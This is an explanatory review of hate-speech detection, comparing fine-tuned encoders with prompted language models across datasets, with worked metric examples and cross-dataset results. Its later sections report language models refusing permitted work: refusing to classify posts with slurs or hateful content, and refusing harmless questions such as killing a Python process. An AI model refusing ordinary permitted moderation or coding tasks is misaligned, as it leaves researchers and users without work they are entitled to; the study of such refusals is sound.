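# Hate-speech detection on unseen datasets: prompted language models compared with fine-tuned encoders

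## The task, the datasets and the ways of testing

Hate-speech detection is the automatic classification of texts, mostly social media posts, by whether they attack people for belonging to some group. Platforms want it because keyword filters catch little besides profanity and human moderators cannot keep up with the volume. Since the early 2010s, researchers have nearly always approached the problem by collecting posts, having people label them, training a classifier on most of the labelled posts and testing it on the rest. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, surveyed studies that also tested such classifiers on other datasets. Performance usually fell, often sharply, which suggests that the standard test had overstated how well the classifiers would do in practice.

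A newer kind of detector, a large language model that follows written instructions, can label posts without training on any hate-speech dataset, so it may avoid the problem. Whether it performs better on unfamiliar data has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on how a dataset's makers defined hate speech, how they found their posts, and which score the experimenters report.

### Hate speech and its neighbours

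No definition of hate speech is universally accepted, but most share a common core. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares earlier definitions and draws from them three conditions that a sentence must meet: it is a deliberate attack, it targets a specific group of people, and it is motivated by aspects of that group's identity. A slur alone is not enough. A forum user's question about where to download National Socialist music is not hate speech, because it attacks nobody. De Gibert and colleagues also label a user's comment about hating one named black comedian as not hateful, because it targets an individual, although they assume that skin colour lies behind it.

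Other researchers would decide the comedian's case differently. Yin and Zubiaga's definition covers attacks on an individual member of a group. *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019), the shared task that produced the HatEval dataset, also counts hateful messages to an individual woman as hate speech. Annotation rules differ on many such points.

Offensive language is a wider category, and most of it is not hate speech. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, defined each term for their annotators. Offensive language was profanity or rudeness meant to insult a person or group. Abusive language was strongly impolite or hurtful language that debases someone or something, or shows intense emotion. Only the definition of hate speech mentioned attributes such as race, religion or gender. The annotators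 could not tell "offensive" from "abusive". When ten to twenty people labelled each of 88 inappropriate tweets, strong agreement was rare, and votes for those two labels were positively correlated. Votes for "hateful" showed no significant correlation with any other label. Founta and colleagues therefore kept "hateful" and merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" into one label.

The term "toxic" is even looser. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) use it for texts with vulgar or profane language, whether or not the texts are abusive or hateful.

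The boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts matters because many posts lie close to it. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hateful words, and asked crowdworkers to sort them. A majority of coders called 5% of the tweets hate speech and 76% offensive only. Many of the offensive tweets quoted rap lyrics or used slurs as everyday speech. Hate speech can also contain no slurs, and the classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained missed one such tweet, which denied everyone but Anglo-Saxon Protestants the right to be alive in the United States.

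### Two kinds of detector

An encoder is a language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Researchers add a classification layer that converts the vector into a probability of hate, then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled posts. The resulting model is small and specialised, and it needs little compute to run. It is hard to beat on data similar to its training data. Edman and colleagues list the best earlier published score for each of 17 tasks related to harmful language, and encoders or ensembles of encoders achieved 13 of those scores.

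An instruction-tuned LLM is a much larger model that generates text and has had further training to follow written requests. It needs no added layer; the user puts the post in a prompt and asks for a label. One prompt from Edman and colleagues describes the model as an expert on hate speech, gives the text, and asks whether it belongs in the category "hateful", allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Zero-shot prompting means asking this way with no labelled examples in the prompt and no training on the task's dataset. Each answer takes far more computation than an encoder's, so Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, use an LLM only to label posts in advance and intend a BERT classifier for the moderation itself.

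### The datasets

Hate speech is rare in ordinary social media posts. Founta and colleagues estimate that abusive tweets make up between 0.1% and 3% of the total, depending on the label, so annotators labelling a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless posts. Most dataset makers have therefore looked for posts that are more likely to be hateful. *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) searched Twitter for slurs and contentious phrases. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) combined three lexicons and added posts from Gab, a smaller social network. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) estimated how hateful each comment was and oversampled the estimated extremes, while leaving every comment some chance of selection. *ETHOS* (Mollas, Chrysopoulou and Karlos, 2020) chose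 comments step by step to balance the categories. De Gibert and colleagues could sample at random because their source was Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

Unlike the other datasets, ToxiGen (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) consists of statements that the language model GPT-3 generated, rather than text collected from a platform.

| Dataset | Year | Platform | Size | Labels | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
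| Waseem and Hovy | 2016 | Twitter | 16,914 tweets | racist (1,972), sexist (3,383), neither (11,559) | 17 search terms; some prolific users |
| Davidson (Davidson and colleagues) | 2017 | Twitter | 24,802 tweets | hate (5%), offensive (76%), neither (17%) | random draw from tweets with Hatebase terms |
| Founta (Founta and colleagues) | 2018 | Twitter | about 80,000 tweets | abusive, hateful, normal, spam; 7.5% of votes "hateful" | seven-eighths random; the rest strongly negative tweets with an offensive word |
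| Stormfront (de Gibert and colleagues) | 2018 | Stormfront forum | 10,568 sentences; 9,916 after cleaning | hate (11%), no hate (86%), two auxiliary labels | random sample across 22 sub-forums |
| HatEval (Basile and colleagues) | 2019 | Twitter | 13,000 English tweets | hate (about 42%) or not, against women or immigrants; also target and aggression | keywords; accounts of likely victims; histories of known haters |
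| HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues) | 2020 | Twitter, Gab | 20,148 posts | hateful (5,935), offensive (5,480), normal (7,814), undecided (919) | lexicon search |
| Measuring Hate Speech (Kennedy and colleagues) | 2020 | YouTube, Twitter, Reddit | 50,070 comments | ten graded questions, combined into one continuous score | stratified by estimated relevance and hatefulness |
| ETHOS (Mollas and colleagues) | 2020 | YouTube, Reddit | 998 comments | hate or not; a second set with detailed labels | active sampling to balance categories |
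| ToxiGen (Hartvigsen and colleagues) | 2022 | none; machine-generated | about 274,000 statements | toxic or benign, about 13 minority groups | GPT-3, prompted with example sentences |

HatEval's organisers chose to over-represent hateful tweets, which make up 42% of the release but only about 10% of everything they annotated. HateXplain draws on two platforms, but Gab supplied 5,227 of its 5,935 hateful posts. ETHOS is much smaller than the other datasets, and its detailed set is smaller still, with 433 comments according to *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a study of cultural bias in hate-speech datasets. The public version of Measuring Hate Speech holds 39,565 comments rather than 50,070. Its scores are continuous, and UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* converts them to a yes-or-no label by treating a score above 0.5 as approximately hate speech.

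Datasets with three or four labels need a similar conversion before they can be compared. Binarisation, the mapping of several labels onto hate and not hate, can change the task. Shubeli and colleagues count a Davidson tweet as hate if most annotators chose "hate", or if most chose "offensive" and at least one chose "hate". They drop the remaining offensive tweets. This leaves 8,904 tweets, and 52.6% of their test tweets count as hate, compared with 5% under the original majority labels. Nearly 70% of the hate class are tweets that most annotators labelled "offensive". As Shubeli and colleagues acknowledge, their Davidson results partly measure the detection of offensive language. Two studies that report results on Davidson can therefore have tested different tasks.

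### Three test settings

HatEval covers only hate speech against women and immigrants. Under its rules, the correct label for a tweet that attacks a religious minority without mentioning either group is "not hate".

In an in-domain test, the team fine-tunes an encoder on HatEval's training tweets and tests it on held-out HatEval tweets. The thousands of training examples can help the encoder classify the test tweets because they reflect how the same annotators separated hateful tweets from others, what the tweets are about and how often they are labelled hateful.

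In a cross-dataset, or out-of-domain, test, the team fine-tunes the encoder on Davidson, the source dataset, and runs it on HatEval, the target dataset, without further training. The encoder has again learned from thousands of labelled tweets, but they were collected with Davidson's keywords and labelled under Davidson's definition. Nothing in the encoder's training indicates that religion is outside HatEval's scope, so it will probably flag the tweet if the wording resembles hateful tweets in Davidson.

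In a zero-shot test, the team gives each HatEval tweet to an instruction-tuned LLM with a question. The team gives the model no labelled posts from either dataset, though its general training may have included some. The model relies on what that training taught it about hate speech and on the wording of the prompt. If the prompt asks only about hate speech, the model will probably answer "yes" for the odd tweet, which is reasonable. If the prompt names HatEval's two targets, it gives the model information about the dataset that the Davidson-trained encoder never got.

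The fairest comparison is between a cross-dataset encoder and a zero-shot LLM, because neither has been given labels from the target dataset. Comparing an in-domain encoder with a zero-shot LLM is also a valid experiment, but it measures how much target labels help.

Studies do not always fit this scheme. The prompts of Shubeli and colleagues include two labelled example posts, one hateful and one not, from outside their three benchmarks, so the method is not strictly zero-shot, although the LLM still has no labels from the target. Edman and colleagues fine-tune an LLM on dozens of English datasets at once, so on any of these datasets it is in the same position as a fine-tuned encoder. Target labels can also influence results indirectly, when experimenters use them to choose a prompt, a decision threshold or the best of several variants. An LLM's general training data may also include the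 public benchmarks, and Shubeli and colleagues could not rule this out for LLaMA-3, their main model. Researchers also use HateCheck, a collection of constructed sentences that each test one ability.

### Precision, recall, macro-F1 and AUC

Take 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful, and a detector that produces these counts (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged as hate | Not flagged | Total |
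|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Other posts | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 60 of 150, or 0.40. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags: 60 of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.48 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot buy a good F1 by flagging everything.

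F1 for the harmless class is calculated the same way. Of the 850 posts that the detector did not flag, 810 were harmless, out of 900 harmless posts in total, which gives an F1 of 0.93. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two class scores, about 0.70 here, so both classes count equally however rare hate is. Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is 0.87 for this detector and 0.90 for a useless one that never flags anything, whose macro-F1 is 0.47. Basile and colleagues ranked the HatEval entries by macro-F1 because they wanted a measure that did not depend on class size.

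A high overall F1 can hide much weaker performance on the hate class. Davidson and colleagues' own classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on the hate class was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51.

All these metrics depend on a threshold. A detector usually gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose how high a score must be, such as 0.5, for the post to be flagged. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and scoring every hateful post above every harmless one gives 1.

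AUC can therefore stay high while F1 falls sharply. On a new dataset, a detector might give every hateful post a score between 0.30 and 0.45 and every harmless post a score below 0.25. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1. With the threshold still at 0.5, the detector flags nothing, and in the example above its macro-F1 would be 0.47. With a threshold of 0.28, it would classify every post correctly, but the experimenter needs some knowledge of the target dataset to choose that threshold.

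The share of hateful posts also affects F1, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. The detector in the table catches 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. At those rates, its macro-F1 would be 0.76 on a dataset with 42% hateful posts, as in HatEval. With 1% hateful posts, which is closer to ordinary traffic, precision on the hate class would fall to 0.06 and macro-F1 to 0.52. The AUC would be the same in both cases, because it measures how often a hateful post scores higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

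Shubeli and colleagues chose AUC because their datasets differ in how much hate they contain. They note the drawback that AUC provides no threshold and no guarantee about recall on the hateful class. AUC also requires a score for every post, which a prompted LLM's "yes" or "no" doesn't provide, so they compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers and average over ten phrasings of the question. Studies that keep only the model's answer have to report F1 or a similar metric.

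This makes it unsafe to compare an AUC from one study with a macro-F1 from another. The detector in the table has a macro-F1 of 0.70, but its AUC on the same posts is about 0.86 if the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width.

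## How a fine-tuned encoder classifies, and what it loses on a new dataset

Fine-tuning adjusts an encoder so that its outputs match the labels of one dataset as closely as possible. The encoder is trained on posts and labels, without the annotation guidelines, so it can use any feature that separates the two classes in that dataset. It can therefore do very well on held-out posts from the same dataset and much worse on posts that other people collected.

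### From a post to a probability

BERT-base, which several of the studies below use, has about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers first trained it on books and English Wikipedia, largely by having it predict hidden words. Fine-tuning starts from the parameters this pretraining produced.

Suppose the post is "They should all go back home". A program called the tokeniser converts it to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are whole words or, for rarer words, fragments. It also adds an artificial token, CLS (short for "classification"), at the front. Every token starts with a vector of 768 numbers. The model's 12 layers then revise these vectors in turn, each computing a token's new vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the post. Researchers call the resulting vectors contextual because the same word gets different vectors in different posts.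 The final vector for "home" here reflects the words "go back" before it, so it differs from the one for "home" in a post about house prices.

The CLS token stands for no particular word, and its final vector serves as a summary of the whole post. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, describe the standard practice, which is to pass only this vector to the classification layer. In the simplest case that layer is linear:

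$$z = Wh + b$$

Here $h$ is the CLS vector, $W$ is a table of 2 × 768 weights and $b$ is a pair of constants. The result $z$ is a pair of scores, one for "hate" and one for "not hate". The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{hate}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{hate}}}}{e^{z_{\text{hate}}} + e^{z_{\text{not}}}}$$

With scores of 1.2 for "hate" and −0.3 for "not hate", the probability of hate is 0.82.

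Training also needs a measure of error. For a single post, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the human label. If the annotators called the example hateful, the loss is 0.20. If they called it harmless, the loss is 1.70, so confident mistakes are expensive. Fine-tuning minimises the average over all $N$ training posts $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

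$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

An optimiser calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 32 posts and at most five passes through the training data. This changes the encoder's layers as well as the classification layer, so the CLS vector comes to represent whatever helps to predict the labels.

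### Why shortcuts lower the loss

The loss formula contains posts and labels but no definition of hate speech, so a model can lower its loss by relying on any word that correlates with the labels. In an invented example, a source dataset has 1,000 posts, 300 of them hateful. The word "border" occurs in 200 posts, and 150 of those are hateful. A model that ignores the text does best by giving every post a 0.3 probability of hate, for an average loss of 0.61. A model that only checks for "border" can output 0.75 when the word is present and 0.19 when it is absent, lowering the average loss to 0.50.

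The same holds for any cue. The lowest average loss that a model can reach by using only a cue $C$ to predict the label $Y$ is

$$H(Y \mid C) = H(Y) - I(Y;C)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the loss without the cue and $I(Y;C)$ is the mutual information between cue and label. Mutual information is above zero whenever the two are statistically related, whatever the reason for the relation.

Now suppose that a target dataset also has 300 hateful posts in 1,000 and 200 posts with "border", but only 60 of those 200 are hateful, so the word no longer helps predict the label. The model still outputs 0.75 for posts with "border" and 0.19 for the rest. Its average loss is 0.73, which is higher than if it ignored the text. Testing on held-out posts from the source dataset would not have revealed the problem, because "border" predicts the label in those posts too.

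Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but is not what the labels are supposed to mean. In hate-speech datasets, the feature can be a slur, the name of a group, a topic, a dialect, or the phrasing of a few people who wrote many of the hateful posts. Some of these are reasonable evidence. Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, point out that "moron" is abusive almost everywhere, whereas "fruit" is almost always harmless but is a homophobic slur in some settings. Training on one dataset gives a classifier no way to distinguish cues that hold almost everywhere from those that depend on the setting.

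### Evidence that classifiers use such cues

The cues are easiest to see in simpler models. Karan and Šnajder trained a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a readable weight, on tweets labelled for racism and sexism. The ten words it weighted most heavily as signs of abuse included "feminazi", but also "howtospotafeminist" and "blondemoment", which look like hashtags, and the ordinary words "models" and "adorable". The last four would be of little use on another platform or in another year.

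An encoder has no such list of word weights, so the evidence about encoders is less direct. De la Peña Sarracén and Rosso (2023), as summarised by Girón and colleagues, found that fine-tuned encoders concentrate attention on hate-associated keywords even when those words don't determine whether a post is hateful. Classification errors also suggest that encoders rely on keywords. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) fine-tuned TimeLMs, a version of RoBERTa further pretrained on tweets, using only HateXplain. The model classified a friendly birthday message as sexist, apparently because the writer used two gendered insults affectionately. The same encoder trained on many datasets together classified the message correctly. Another version, trained only on racist and sexist tweets, missed posts with slurs against disabled people and gay people.

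Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a larger-scale example of missing cues. They trained BERT on OLID, a set of 14,100 tweets labelled offensive or not. A search of OLID for sexist terms from a hate lexicon produced only 55 hits. On Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the model labelled 57% of the sexist tweets as not offensive. They suggest that many of these tweets are sexist only by implication, so missing vocabulary may not fully explain the errors.

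An encoder may also use dialect as a cue. Swamy and colleagues cite a count of 2,161 tweets in the Davidson dataset that were in African American English, contained the n-word and were labelled offensive or hateful, although the writers had used the word informally or to mark group membership. Training on such labels rewards an encoder for treating features of the dialect as signs of abuse.

HateCheck is a more systematic test because it includes constructed sentences in which hateful words appear in negated statements or in replies that condemn hate. Girón and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa trained on HateXplain had AUCs of 0.600 and 0.568 on HateCheck, where random scores would give 0.5. The poor results might be partly because short constructed sentences are unlike social media posts. But Llama 3.2 1B, a small text-generating model they fine-tuned on the same HateXplain posts,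 reached 0.770, so the training data did contain usable information.

### How the loss came to light, 2018 to 2023

The early studies used models that are now obsolete. Karan and Šnajder tested a support vector machine on nine datasets of abusive language from Twitter, Wikipedia, Fox News and a newspaper's comment pages. When trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, it had an F1 of 0.74 on held-out tweets and between 0.19 and 0.43 on the other eight datasets. More training data did not compensate for the change of dataset. A model trained on 143,614 Wikipedia comments had an F1 of 0.05 on the newspaper comments, compared with 0.82 for one trained on 730 of the newspaper's own comments.

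That last contrast needs care because about 63% of the newspaper comments counted as abusive, against 10% of the Wikipedia comments. Flagging every newspaper comment would give an F1 of 0.77. The Wikipedia model scored 0.05, so it must have caught fewer than one in twenty of the abusive comments. A lower threshold might have caught more, but the F1 score alone doesn't show how many.

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt several published detectors and tested each on data from the other papers. A neural network trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets fell from a macro-F1 of 0.83 to 0.28 on Davidson and 0.44 on a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.49 on Davidson. The network scored lower because it labelled 77% of Davidson's offensive but non-hateful tweets as hate speech. A large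 part of the drop on Davidson therefore comes from the distinction between offence and hate, which the network had not learned from its training data.

Gröndahl and colleagues retrained four architectures on each dataset and found that scores on the same dataset differed by at most seven points between architectures. They concluded that the architecture mattered less than the type of data and the labelling criteria, and that the neural networks had probably learned features similar to short word sequences.

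BERT raised the question of whether better pretraining would change this. Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned it on four Twitter datasets, counting both hateful and offensive tweets as positive, and tested every combination. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | **0.88** | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | **0.94** | 0.92 | 0.68 |
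| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | **0.93** | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | **0.77** |

The loss depends heavily on which datasets are used for training and testing. BERT trained on Waseem and Hovy lost 35 points on Davidson. By 2019, users or Twitter had removed so many of the Waseem and Hovy tweets that only 17 racist ones remained available, so Swamy and colleagues had in effect trained a detector of sexism and tested it on offensive language in general. BERT trained on Davidson lost only two points on Founta, and BERT trained on OLID did better on Founta than on OLID's own test set. Most positive tweets in Founta are labelled "abusive", and the OLID model flagged 97% of those, compared with 78% of the tweets labelled "hateful". Transfer seems to be easy when a model can score well on both datasets mainly by detecting crude language.

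Wullach and colleagues avoided this mixture by discarding tweets that were offensive or abusive but not hateful, but the drop remained. Tested on Founta, BERT had an F1 of 0.69 for the hate class when it was also trained on Founta. When it was trained on one other dataset instead, its F1 averaged 0.31, and the highest score was 0.45, from training on Davidson.

Some earlier in-domain scores were also too high. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) re-examined two detectors that had set records on Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Yin and Zubiaga report that one team had extracted features from the training and test posts together. The other had duplicated posts from the rare class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could appear in both the training and test sets. Both detectors scored around 30 macro-F1 points lower on HatEval.

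Antypas and Camacho-Collados ran the broadest of these comparisons. They collected 13 datasets, kept only the English tweets, removed near-duplicates and converted all the labels to hate or not hate. They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, TimeLMs and BERTweet, an encoder pretrained entirely on tweets, separately on each of 12 datasets; the thirteenth had no non-hateful tweets. The best training dataset for each encoder gave an average macro-F1 of only 57 to 61 across the 12 test sets.

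An encoder's score could fall sharply on a new dataset even when the topic was the same. BERTweet trained on a dataset about sexism scored 87 on held-out tweets from that dataset and 52 on another that consists mostly of sexist and harmless tweets. Some of the steepest drops came on tweets about East Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic. TimeLMs trained on a dataset of racist, sexist and harmless tweets scored 88 in-domain and 10 on the pandemic tweets, and BERTweet trained on Measuring Hate Speech scored 89 and 13. After conversion, 97% of the pandemic tweets counted as hateful, and labelling all of them hateful would have scored 49, so both encoders must have missed most of the hateful tweets. Antypas and Camacho-Collados suggest that the other datasets hardly cover this kind of prejudice.

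### Encoder results from 2026

All these studies report F1 scores, so part of each drop may come from a threshold that no longer fits. Girón and colleagues avoided this by using AUC. They fine-tuned four base-size encoders with the same settings on each of three source datasets (Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and Stormfront). They then tested each model, with no further training, on held-out posts from its source, the other two datasets, ETHOS and HateCheck.

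In the table, "elsewhere" is the plain average of the four out-of-domain AUCs. The last column divides it by the in-domain AUC.

| Source dataset | Encoder | In-domain AUC | AUC elsewhere | Relative AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | BERT | 0.869 | 0.742 | 85% |
| | RoBERTa | 0.872 | 0.738 | 85% |
| | ModernBERT | 0.877 | 0.751 | 86% |
| | DeBERTa | 0.763 | 0.778 | 102% |
| HateXplain | BERT | 0.866 | 0.688 | 79% |
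| | RoBERTa | 0.873 | 0.709 | 81% |
| | ModernBERT | 0.859 | 0.680 | 79% |
| | DeBERTa (failed or inverted) | 0.149 | 0.288 | 193% |
| Stormfront | BERT | 0.845 | 0.665 | 79% |
| | RoBERTa | 0.890 | 0.751 | 84% |
| | ModernBERT | 0.856 | 0.694 | 81% |
| | DeBERTa | 0.615 | 0.500 | 81% |

The encoders other than DeBERTa lose between 0.13 and 0.18. For BERT trained on Measuring Hate Speech, this means that a harmless post outranks a hateful one in 26% of pairs, up from 13%. Because the ranking itself is worse, the threshold and the share of hateful posts don't fully explain the drop.

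ModernBERT, published years after BERT, does about as well as the older encoders. RoBERTa has a clear lead only when Stormfront is the source. Small differences here may be noise because Girón and colleagues give only one figure per combination. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that changing only the random starting values could move macro-F1 by as much as eight points on one dataset, even though they froze BERT and trained only the classification layer. Wullach and colleagues used full fine-tuning and measured a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across repeated runs. Random variation of this kind is unlikely to explain AUC drops of 0.13 or more across three encoders and three sources.

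DeBERTa fine-tuned on HateXplain had an in-domain AUC of 0.149. This is far worse than chance, which means that the model separated the classes well but gave the higher scores to the harmless posts. Reversing its scores would give 0.851 in-domain and 0.712 elsewhere, very close to RoBERTa. The most likely cause is a swapped label or score, though Girón and colleagues do not discuss it. The run should not count as evidence about DeBERTa. DeBERTa's training on Stormfront seems to have failed, since its AUC was 0.615 in-domain and exactly chance elsewhere.

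### What relative AUC can hide

Girón and colleagues use relative AUC to express how much of its performance a model keeps:

$$\text{relative AUC} = 100 \times \frac{\text{AUC on the target dataset}}{\text{AUC on held-out source posts}}$$

A model can reach a relative AUC near 100%, which is supposed to indicate robustness, by performing poorly on its source dataset. The inverted DeBERTa run has by far the best relative AUC in the table. On Stormfront, DeBERTa and ModernBERT both keep 81% of their source AUC, but one performs at chance on new data and the other has an AUC of 0.694. A model that falls from an AUC of 0.87 to chance (0.5) still keeps 57%.

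DeBERTa trained on Measuring Hate Speech has a relative AUC of 102%, partly because its in-domain score is about 0.11 below those of the other encoders. It also has the highest average on the other datasets, but its lead over BERT there is 0.036, much less than their relative AUCs of 102% and 85% suggest.

For models trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the study's relative AUCs on HateCheck also do not match the AUCs it reports. BERT's 0.663 divided by 0.869 is 76%, but the study gives 94%. As a result, it reports an average of 90% for BERT, instead of the 85% in the table above.

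Girón and colleagues intend the ratio to control for differences in how hard the datasets are, but its denominator reflects only the source dataset. A better control is to hold the target fixed and change the training data. On Stormfront's test posts, BERT has an AUC of 0.845 if trained on Stormfront, 0.797 if trained on Measuring Hate Speech and 0.777 if trained on HateXplain, so training on another dataset lowers AUC by 0.05 to 0.07. The drop is 0.16 to 0.20 on HateXplain's test posts and 0.20 to 0.27 on those of Measuring Hate Speech. The loss therefore depends at least as much on the target dataset as on the encoder.

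### Does pretraining on hateful text help?

One possible remedy is to train the encoder on hateful language before fine-tuning. Caselli and colleagues created HateBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on about 43 million tokens from Reddit communities banned for hateful, offensive or abusive content. According to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021), HateBERT outperformed BERT on all three datasets in Caselli and colleagues' experiments, including HatEval. The Reddit comments could help the encoder learn the vocabulary, but they had no hate labels, so the source dataset still determined which cues lowered the loss in fine-tuning.

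Masud and colleagues trained one encoder layer at a time, together with the classification layer, and recorded each encoder's best macro-F1 on seven datasets. HateBERT's lead over BERT was small, never more than 1.4 points. BERTweet, which was pretrained on ordinary tweets, beat HateBERT on six of the seven datasets. Masud and colleagues think BERTweet benefits because most hate-speech datasets consist of tweets or similarly short texts. In a separate test with all encoder layers frozen, plain BERT with a larger classification layer often matched HateBERT.

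These comparisons are in-domain, so they don't establish whether HateBERT loses less on a new dataset. BERTweet, at least, loses a lot despite its pretraining. Masud and colleagues tested its best OLID-trained version on Dynabench, a collection of posts that people wrote specially for a hate-speech dataset, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.82 on OLID to 0.49. A version trained on Dynabench fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when tested on OLID.

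## How a prompted language model classifies, and the errors it makes

A prompted LLM relies on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt to classify text, whereas a fine-tuned encoder learns from a dataset's labels. The LLM therefore avoids the shortcuts an encoder learns from its source dataset, but its definition of hate speech may be broader or narrower than that of the target dataset's annotators.

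### Where the model's idea of hate speech comes from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The text includes hateful posts, news reports about them, replies that condemn them, dictionary entries for slurs, and arguments over whether some remark was racist. A model that predicts all this well has learned a lot about what people call hateful.

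Instruction tuning then trains the model on written requests paired with suitable answers, which can include hate-speech detection or a similar task. *Respectful or Toxic?* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) tested FLAN-T5, a model whose developers had already trained it to detect toxic language. The test was "zero-shot" only in the sense that the model had no labels from the test dataset.

Safety training adjusts the model further, partly to stop it from writing hateful text. It often uses data on which of several answers people or other models prefer. This training may also change how the model labels other people's posts. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) suspected this in *Don't Go To Extremes* because some LLMs refuse harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a Python process. They did not compare the same model with and without safety training, so the link is a hypothesis.

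Researchers can rarely trace an error back to one of these stages. LLaMA-3's pretraining data, for example, are not public. OLMo is an exception because its pretraining, instruction and preference data are all public, which is partly why Shubeli and colleagues included it in their experiments.

### From a prompt to a score

Shubeli and colleagues prompted LLaMA-3 to act as a hate-speech reviewer and answer only 0 or 1. The prompt then gives two labelled example posts, followed by a question and the post to classify. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities, as it does in an encoder.

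Only two of the probabilities matter here. For a given post and prompt variant $i$, the score is the probability of "1" as a share of the probability of "0" and "1" together:

$$q_i = \frac{P_i(1)}{P_i(0) + P_i(1)}$$

The final score averages this over the $n$ variants, ten in this case:

$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

Fine-tuning fits an encoder's two scores to a dataset's labels, whereas the LLM's scores come from the same output layer it uses to generate any other text.

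Suppose that a post crudely insults a politician and mentions her religion in passing. Three prompts might give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Question | P(1) | P(0) | All other tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain hateful or offensive language? | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Does it express hatred toward a group? | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Does it threaten a person or group? | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

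The average is 0.57, so with a threshold of 0.5 the post counts as hate. A majority vote among the three prompts would have given the opposite label. The prompts give different results because each tests for something different, and averaging doesn't show which test was the right one.

The ten real variants differ in similar ways. One covers only remarks on sexual orientation, another threats, and another hate symbols or coded language. All ten contain the word "offensive". A high average score is therefore evidence that a post is offensive or hateful in some sense, which is a wider category than hate speech.

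Reading the probabilities directly gives every post a score, as AUC requires, and the scores hardly vary. When Shubeli and colleagues recomputed the output layer at higher numerical precision, no score changed by more than 0.016. But the experimenter needs access to the token probabilities, and the rescaled score doesn't show how likely the model was to answer at all. In the third row of the table, 40% of the probability was on other tokens, which might include the first word of a refusal.

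### Written answers and refusals

The alternative is to let the model write its answer and then search the text for a label. Girón and colleagues asked their models for a short justification followed by "Yes" or "No" between two tags. Some outputs contained no usable answer, because the model either refused due to the hateful content or wrote a relevant explanation but did not follow the format. Smaller models did this more often.

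Language models are more likely to refuse certain kinds of post. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems and found that Mistral Large frequently refused to score sentences containing slurs. For *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues used an uncensored version of Llama 2 to write background notes on tweets, to keep safeguards from interfering.

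How researchers handle refusals can change a study's results a lot. For example, a model might refuse to classify 40 of 100 hateful posts and flag 50 of the other 60. Its recall is then 0.83 if the researchers drop the refused posts, 0.50 if they count them as "not hate", and 0.90 if they count them as "hate".

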